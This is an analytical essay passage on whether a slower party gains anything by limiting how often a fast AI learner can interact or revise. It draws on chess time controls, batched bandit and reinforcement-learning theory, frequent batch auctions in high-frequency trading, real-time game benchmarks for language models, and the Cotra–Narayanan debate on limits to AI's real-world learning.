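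Running a thousand copies of the AI changes none of these figures if they all play one human. But if they play a thousand humans who share a habit, they have all the observations they need after one round. One of those humans couldn't protect themselves by playing more slowly, because the other 999 would already have revealed the habit, so all of them would have to slow down together. A company can protect itself more easily than a crowd of strangers can, because it decides how all its branches behave. It could let only one branch deal with the AI, or give the branches different policies.

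### When longer gaps help the faster thinker

Longer gaps protect the human in the guessing game because the AI is short of samples. In a game with known rules, such as chess, the AI is short only of time to calculate, and longer gaps give it more. In correspondence chess, for example, players may take days over each move.

Suppose a person and a program switch from three minutes a move to three days a move. The program calculates around the clock, so its thinking time grows by a factor of 1,440, or about 10.5 doublings. The person has to sleep and work, so they might study the position for three hours, which is 60 times as long as before, or about 5.9 doublings. If each doubling is worth 60 rating points to either player, the program gains about 630 points and the person about 355. The program's lead therefore grows by about 275 points.

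If the person could also use the whole three days, both would gain 630 points and the lead would stay the same. The program would gain far more extra steps than the person, but under this rule the points gained depend on the number of doublings. Slowing down therefore hurts the slower party if the faster thinker uses more of the gap or gains more from each doubling.

Slowing the pace can also backfire if the faster agent needs more time to calculate than a short gap between rounds allows. Suppose that finding the best move takes a billion dependent steps, and that every move changes the problem. An agent that completes 50,000 steps a second needs 5.6 hours, which is too long at ten rounds a day but fits within a one-day gap. The ordinary agent, at 50 steps a second, needs 231 days, so the slower pace helps only the faster agent.

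For the best chess programs today, extra time seems to be worth much less than 60 points per doubling. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer chess forum, Blass (2026) says that doubling a program's speed used to gain about 70 points but gains today's top programs almost none. Older tests in Rebel 13's *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* matched a leading program against a copy of itself with more time, and they also suggest that the gains are smaller in longer games.

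Slower chess games may narrow the gap between a person and a top program, even though the program remains far stronger. A program that already makes almost no mistakes gains little from extra time, while a person can use it to avoid mistakes, and good play by both sides usually leads to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

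The effect is easier to see when the program starts with a handicap. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, plays people online without one or more of its pieces. According to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, extra time in these games helps the weaker player much more than the program. A program that starts a piece down usually needs its opponent to make mistakes. With more time, the opponent makes fewer of them, and the program's own extra time doesn't make up for that.

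The post concludes that anyone who can beat Leela in slow games when starting a knight ahead has a "fair time control", a pace at which the two are evenly matched. For strong grandmasters, that pace is probably in the blitz range, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. A grandmaster who could insist on a slower game would then be the favourite.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) describes games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight and usually moved within two seconds. Its opponents, who included international masters and a grandmaster, started with limits such as three minutes for the whole game. After Leela had scored over 86% in 300 games against these strong players, the organiser allowed them an extra second per move, and almost all of them switched to the longer limit.

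Correspondence chess players have also used the long gaps between moves to consult chess programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes the large winning margins that were possible before programs became strong enough to matter. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and as late as 1996 a player won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. The international federation now allows players to use programs. In the 32nd world championship, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum discussion titled *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

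Both sides in those games had access to similar programs, so the results are weak evidence of how an unaided person would do. But they suggest that a slower party can gain a lot from a long gap if it can consult a fast thinker of its own.

### How few revisions a learner needs

A slower party may also be able to limit how often the AI changes its behaviour. Suppose the guessing game lasts 1,000 rounds and the human keeps the 60% habit throughout. The AI sees every choice but has to keep guessing the same side until its next permitted revision. An AI that knew the habit would win 200. The table shows how much less an AI wins on average if it doesn't know the habit but times its revisions as well as possible.

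| Revisions allowed | Best times to revise | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| 1 | after round 100 | 28 |
| 2 | after rounds 37 and 161 | 14.5 |
| 3 | after rounds 19, 69 and 189 | 10.6 |
| Every round | – | 5 |

An AI cut from 999 revisions to three loses less than 6 out of a possible 200 if it chooses when to make them. The timing matters more than the number. If the human instead allowed revisions only after rounds 250, 500 and 750, the AI would lose 50. It would need 24 evenly spaced revisions to do as well as with three that it timed itself.

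In this game the AI learns the same amount whichever side it guesses. A learner usually has a harder problem, called a bandit problem, in which it sees only the result of the option it tries. A batch is a run of rounds that the learner has to plan in advance, so a learner with three batches can revise its plan twice.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, took their example from medicine, where doctors treat a whole group of patients before they design the next trial. With two treatments, their method works like this:

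1. In each batch except the last, give both treatments equally often.
2. After each batch, test whether one treatment is clearly better. If so, use only that one from then on.
3. If neither is clearly better when the last batch begins, use the one with the better average so far.

There is no reason to experiment in the last batch, because the learner can never use the results.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the results to any fixed number of options. With T rounds and M batches, the regret in the worst case grows roughly as

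T^(1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

The figures below are from the formula for 10,000 rounds, which take 1,000 days at ten a day. They leave out constants, logarithms and the number of options, so they are useful only for comparison.

| Batches | Growth of regret | At 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| 10,000 | T^(1/2) | 100 |

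Such a small number of batches is enough because each batch reduces how much the learner can lose per round in the next. Suppose the learner is willing to lose about *a* in each batch, and that a bad choice loses at most 1 per round. The first batch can then last *a* rounds. After *t* rounds, the learner can drop any option that is worse than the best by much more than 1/√*t*. Each later round then loses at most about 1/√*t*, so the next batch can run until about round *a*√*t* before the learner loses another *a*.

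The first batch ends at round a, the second at a^1.5, the third at a^1.75, and so on, with the exponent's distance from 2 halving each time. With three batches and 10,000 rounds, a is 193, so the learner revises after rounds 193 and 2,683, on about days 19 and 268.

The number of batches a learner needs to get close to the best possible worst-case performance grows only as log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Squaring T adds about one batch, so a learner needs about one more batch for 100 million rounds than for 10,000.

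A learner with so few batches does badly on easy problems. If one option is far better than the rest, a learner that can revise at any time might discover this after 20 rounds, while the learner with three batches has to keep trying the others until round 193. To do nearly as well as possible on each problem, a learner has to check soon after it has enough evidence, whenever that is. If it revises after 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, and so on, it never waits more than about twice as long as necessary, and ten revisions cover 10,000 rounds.

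On this schedule, each doubling of the contest's length adds one revision, so the number of revisions grows as log T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) proves that once a learner has a certain multiple of log T batches, revising after every round improves its regret by at most a constant factor. Gao and colleagues show that the learner can't achieve this with many fewer batches, since it needs at least about log T ÷ log log T. They also find that choosing each revision time based on earlier results gives little advantage over the best schedule fixed in advance.

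The best option sometimes depends on the circumstances, as when a shop might do best to offer a discount to only some customers. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies a learner that doesn't know how often its two options are almost equally good. Not knowing this doesn't increase the regret of a learner that can revise its choices at any time. But a learner with few batches has to start planning their lengths before it knows how hard the problem is. This makes its regret larger than a better-informed learner's with the same number of batches, by a factor that grows as a power of T.

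If only one feature of the customer matters and payoffs change smoothly with it, their formula puts this factor at at least about 9 for two batches and 10,000 rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms. With five batches, the factor is at least about 1.3. The penalty also disappears here at about log log T batches.

### Limiting revisions against a changing opponent

All these results assume that each option's average payoff stays the same. A human with a fixed habit therefore gains little by limiting the AI's revisions, but one whose behavior changes can gain a lot.

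Esfandiari and colleagues show this with two options that both pay nothing at first. At a random moment, one of them starts to pay 1 in every round. A learner in the middle of a batch can't respond until the batch ends. On average the change comes halfway through a batch, and half the time the learner is already using the right option, so it loses about a quarter of the batch. With T rounds and B equal batches, the expected loss is

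T ÷ (4B)

For 10,000 rounds and four batches, that is 625.

If payoffs can change in any way and batch lengths are fixed in advance, a learner needs roughly as many batches as the number of rounds divided by the number of options to match one that revises freely. For two options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,000 batches. A learner that chooses its own revision times still needs at least about the square root of that number, or 71. With fixed payoffs, four or five batches were nearly enough.

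In the guessing game, the human could toss a coin to choose a new favoured side right after each time the AI revises. Everything the AI knew would then be out of date, and it would win nothing on average. A human who could see which side the AI would guess for the next 20 rounds could do even better by choosing the other side every time. The AI could best protect itself by tossing a coin in each round.

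But limiting an opponent's revisions can also make that opponent the leader. In the earlier game where firms choose quantities, leading is better, so a firm that stopped its rival from changing its quantity would put the rival in the better position. Limiting revisions is therefore most useful in games where following is better.

### Problems with many stages

A learner needs more revisions if it can reach later parts of a problem only by getting the earlier parts right. Suppose a negotiation has 12 stages. At each stage, one of ten possible offers keeps the talks going and the rest end them. The right offer at each stage is the same in every negotiation.

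With ten negotiations per batch, the AI can try every opening offer once and find the right one. It then revises its plan and does the same for the second stage. With 1,000 negotiations per batch, it can try every combination of the first three offers.

| Negotiations per batch | Stages learned per batch | Batches | Total negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 4,000 |
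| 1 million | 6 | 2 | 2 million |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 1 | 1 trillion |

Extra samples can replace revisions here, but each additional stage that the AI learns per batch takes ten times as many.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of problems with H stages. If the learner makes K attempts in total and has A actions to choose from at each stage, about H + log log K batches are enough for near-optimal regret. It needs at least about

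H ÷ log_A K + log log K

The first term comes from exploring the stages, and the second is the same as for a fixed set of options. The example has the same form: with 12 stages, ten offers and 1,000 negotiations per batch, the AI needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 batches to explore.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an "information boundary" that moves forward only a few stages with each revision. If an early stage of a medical treatment doesn't work, for example, the patient may refuse to continue, and the doctors learn little about the later stages. In the video game Breakout, a player who loses the ball early never sees the screen with most of the bricks gone.

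They also find that the number of batches needed depends on whether the learner can vary its behaviour within a batch. If it can mix many ways of acting, for example by treating different patients differently, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. If it has to follow one fixed rule throughout each batch, the number can also grow in proportion to the number of features that describe a situation. A slower party could therefore slow the AI's learning further by requiring it to apply one fixed rule to everyone until the next revision.

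Even without that requirement, a learner can need more batches when there are many features. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that with d features, a learner limited to a reasonable number of samples may need at least about log log d batches, so no fixed number of batches is enough for every problem.

For two-player zero-sum games, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (Qiao and Wang, 2024) obtains nearly the same limits as Zhang and colleagues. The program controls both players during training and, after each batch, drops the strategies that can't be part of an equilibrium. It learns to play safely against any opponent, in a way that doesn't depend on a particular human's habits. One of the paper's examples is self-driving cars, which collect new data every second, while new driving software takes weeks to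 install.

Equal intervals also increase regret in problems with stages. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, a 2023 paper, gives a method that divides K attempts into B equal batches and has regret that grows roughly as √K + K ÷ B. With 10,000 attempts, it takes 100 batches to make the second term as small as the first. If the learner instead chooses when to revise as it goes, the number of batches it needs grows only as a power of log K.

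Copies can shorten each batch of negotiations, but they still need to revise their approach between batches. If 1,000 copies negotiate at the same time with 1,000 people who all respond to the same sequence of 12 offers, each batch takes only as long as one negotiation. If the copies can revise after each batch, they learn the whole sequence in the time of four negotiations. If the people allow a revision only once a month, the copies must wait about three months to try the last three offers. Even a million copies would have to wait one month to try the last six.

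## The pace in practice: trading rules, deadlines and other sources of data

High-frequency trading firms use computers that react to news within millionths of a second. They compete mostly on reaction time, because they all see the same news and know how to respond. The exchange's rules for handling orders set the pace of the competition and determine how much a head start is worth.

### A race to reach the exchange

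An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell. Firms called market makers keep offers on both sides of the list and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and five other firms try to buy the shares first.

The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all six firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first one time in six. The other five times, a rival pays £50 less than the shares are worth. A firm that was always slightly faster than the rest would win every time.

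In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame exchange rules for latency arbitrage, the practice of profiting from public news by trading on it before others can react. When an exchange treats time as continuous and processes orders one at a time, somebody profits from public news even if everyone sees it at the same moment. Firms therefore keep paying for faster connections, and market makers cover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs other investors money.

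### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would work like this:

1. It collects orders and cancellations for a tenth of a second without acting on any of them.
2. It ranks the buy orders from the highest price down and the sell orders from the lowest price up.
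3. It finds the price at which the quantities match, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price.
4. It publishes the result and carries unfilled orders over to the next auction.

If the market maker is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) slower than a rival, it can still cancel in time after almost any news. It fails only if the news comes in one particular stretch of 10 microseconds near the end of the interval, just early enough for the rival's order to get in and too late for the cancellation. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is

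10 microseconds ÷ 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 10,000

A head start that was worth £50 each time is now worth half a penny on average. It is worth even less if several rivals are equally fast, because their orders enter the same auction and the highest bid wins. They bid the price up towards £10.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

| Head start | Share of news for which it matters |
|---|---|
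| 10 microseconds | 0.01% |
| 1 millisecond | 1% |
| 10 milliseconds | 10% |
| 100 milliseconds or more | 100% |

The last row applies to people. With auctions every tenth of a second, someone who takes a quarter of a second to react to news would miss at least two. The exchange would have to hold auctions 25 seconds apart to reduce that delay to 1% of the time between them. Such frequent auctions do protect traders with slightly slower computers from those with slightly faster ones. Serial speed still has some value, because a faster program can do more calculation before each auction closes.

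### What the race costs

Ordinary market records don't show who tried to trade and failed. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over 43 days in 2015. They looked for races, meaning moments when several traders went after the same offer and at least one failed.

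In the study's data, each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than a losing one but was processed first because of random variation in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

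The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so the fastest firms often lost to each other. Overall, the races cost other traders about 0.53 of a basis point, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

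These figures measure latency arbitrage but don't show whether a new design would fix it. The 17% assumes that the design would eliminate latency arbitrage and that traders would otherwise behave as before.

### A delay that helped the fast

Some exchanges have tried a simpler change, adding a short delay to incoming orders. An equal delay for every message doesn't change who wins a race on that exchange. Exchanges can instead delay only the orders that accept an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel their offers. The consultancy Greenwich argues that this is a sensible defence against latency arbitrage.

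The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay, randomly set between one and three milliseconds. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that the delay increased the profits of fast market makers on Alpha at the expense of other market makers and of the market as a whole.

An investor who wants a large number of shares often has to buy on several exchanges at once. A fast market maker could see the investor's purchase on another exchange and withdraw its offer on Alpha before the delayed order took effect. A slower market maker might not react in time even with the three-millisecond delay. The delay therefore protected market makers that were fast enough to use it, even from ordinary investors who had no speed advantage.

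Traders can't escape the harm that Chen and colleagues found to the wider market by staying away from Alpha. Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics* includes the reply that nobody has to trade on Alpha if they don't like its rules, which doesn't account for this harm. In the United States, the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a similar delay in 2017, but the regulator did not approve it.

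The Canadian result is evidence only against one-sided delays. Batch auctions hold everyone's orders until the same moment, so the result doesn't count against them. It also matches the chess example, where longer gaps between moves helped whichever side could do more in that time.

### Games that keep moving while the AI thinks

In many settings neither party chooses the pace. A driver has to react to traffic at the speed it moves, and a program that controls a machine has to keep up with the machine. Developers therefore have to choose between large models, which usually give better answers, and small ones, which give them sooner. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) introduced tests of this trade-off in simulated high-frequency trading and the fighting game Street Fighter.

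*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measures how much time pressure lowers a leading model's performance. It introduces 100 small visual games, including one where the player types a code by clicking the keys of a rotating keyboard. Each game can run at normal speed, run more slowly, or pause until the model acts. The table shows the share of games that GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest difficulty.

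| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning helped a great deal when the game waited for the AI's move, but hardly at all when the game kept running. One of the researchers tried 20 of the games for the first time and solved nine, compared with about two expected at Astra's rate, though this is one person and a small sample. The AI is the slower player in these games, and it does better when the game is slowed down.

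*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast model with a slow one in six kinds of game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario game, and found a similar result. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer, while Jev, a model that only chooses from a list of possible actions, took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they were paused, but it scored far lower at normal speed.

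| Model | Seconds per answer | Average score at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 | 7.42 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 1.51 |

The best-scoring model took more than three times as long as the fastest. Among models that answer within a second, answer quality matters more than further speed.

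Models can also learn to manage their time. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on games that ran in real time, let it see changes in the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually raised the speed. When the time per move fell from 400 tokens to 50, it lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one. The version trained only on games that paused while it reasoned lost nearly all of its reward. Part of the weakness in real-time games therefore comes from training and could shrink without faster chips.

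Another approach is to run a quick model and a slow one together. Wen and colleagues found that this pairing consistently did better than either type alone. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, however, the pairing lost 60% of its reward on familiar tasks as the time per move shrank, and scored well below the model trained on a live clock.

### Does the real world set a speed limit?

A larger version of the same question is how fast AI can learn jobs it can practise only among people. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated this with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025).

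Narayanan thinks that AI will have to learn much of what it needs by doing real tasks inside organisations. An agent that books travel has to meet unusual cases before it can learn to handle them, and customers may not want to put up with its failures. He thinks the harm done by errors matters as much as the supply of data. A poor report from a research assistant wastes some time, but a shopping agent's mistake wastes money. When GPT-4 came out, he says, everyone expected such agents within a week, but they were held back by problems with reliability, security and context. He had seen no evidence that more compute alone would make agents reliable.

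Cotra thinks practice in games, code and simulations might transfer to real work. Ten million attempts at video games might cut the real-world data an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million examples to 10,000. She suspects agents are unreliable mainly because they are bad at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from little data. If they matched humans at both, they might become reliable without a long period of collecting examples for each job.

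Cotra's figures describe an agent that needs a thousandth as many samples. At ten cases a day, collecting 10 million examples would take about 2,700 years, while collecting 10,000 would take under three. A thousand copies, each in a different office, could collect 10 million in the same time as one copy collects 10,000, if that many offices accepted them. Narayanan's limit therefore depends on how many people accept an AI that is still learning, and Cotra argues that the AI may not need many.

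They largely agree on what evidence would settle the question. Narayanan would see it as strong evidence against the speed limit if an AI learned a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in a laboratory. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also convince him, even if it were slow and expensive, because he expects costs to fall.

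The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 support Cotra on one point, since the best models now learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people do. But losing those games does no harm, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to work where mistakes can do serious harm.

### How control of the pace leaks

Someone who limits how often an AI can interact with them doesn't limit its other sources of information. Each source makes up for the missing interactions in a different way.

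When one person slows down, copies of an AI can still learn from other people, to the extent that those people behave like the first. An AI company can also collect data from its own staff, regardless of what its customers allow. Market makers on TSX Alpha similarly learned from trades on other exchanges while Alpha held the investor's order.

Sample efficiency and compute matter again when the AI has records of past behaviour. An AI that finds 65 of the human's old choices in the guessing game knows the favoured side before the first round. A short record favours the agent that can learn the most from each entry, while millions of emails or past contracts favour the agent that can process them all. Records can be out of date, though, and they rarely show how a person would react to something the AI has not yet tried.

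In a simulator, an AI can again use both its serial speed and its copies, because it can practise at its own pace and in many places at once. Pan and colleagues used simulated play to combine the strengths of their slow and fast models. Between games, the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions in paused games, and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played alone at normal speed. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

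Instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote by thinking about the failures, without any practice, left the score at 13.08. A single round that included both the slow model's practice and trial runs by Jev raised it to 19.35. Nobody can pause a human opponent and restart from a saved position, so preparing for a person this way would again require a good model of that person.

An agent can also make up for low serial speed by preparing a fast program to act for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write code, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The share of games it solved at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%, still far below the 75% it reached when the games were paused, because some situations are hard to prepare for.

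### The cost of being slow

The slower party also loses business by slowing down. Suppose a wholesaler makes ten deals a day with AI buyers. Each deal would earn 1, but the buyers know the wholesaler's habits and take 0.2 of it, which leaves 0.8 per deal, or 8 a day. With one deal a day, the wholesaler can earn at most 1, even if the buyers learn nothing.

It would be better to make all ten deals at a fixed time each day. As in a batch auction, this would not reduce trade, but the buyers could no longer react between deals, so fast reactions would lose most of their value. The buyers would still see ten deals a day and learn the wholesaler's habits from these samples as quickly as before.

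Customers who don't want to wait until the fixed time may go to a competitor. An exchange that was the only one to switch to batch auctions would run the same risk, because American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. Aquilina and colleagues add that the firms that profit from the speed race have good reason to defend the present rules. Retailers can gain by slowing down to weekly repricing, but only if their rivals respond with higher prices.

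Cotra describes how competition could end human control of the pace. If every other company lets an AI make its decisions, a chief executive who insists on reviewing every decision may be unable to compete, and people might end up running companies in name only. Narayanan agrees that companies will come to depend on AI, but he expects this to take decades and compares it to their dependence on the internet. He also doubts that AI would give any one company a lasting edge, because its competitors could use the same system.

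In computer security, defenders can't make attackers slow down. Narayanan points to the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran until 2016. In this contest, automated systems had to defend themselves within seconds, where human teams might take days or weeks. He thinks defenders need that speed to have the advantage, and he wants such contests held regularly to measure whether attackers or defenders are ahead.
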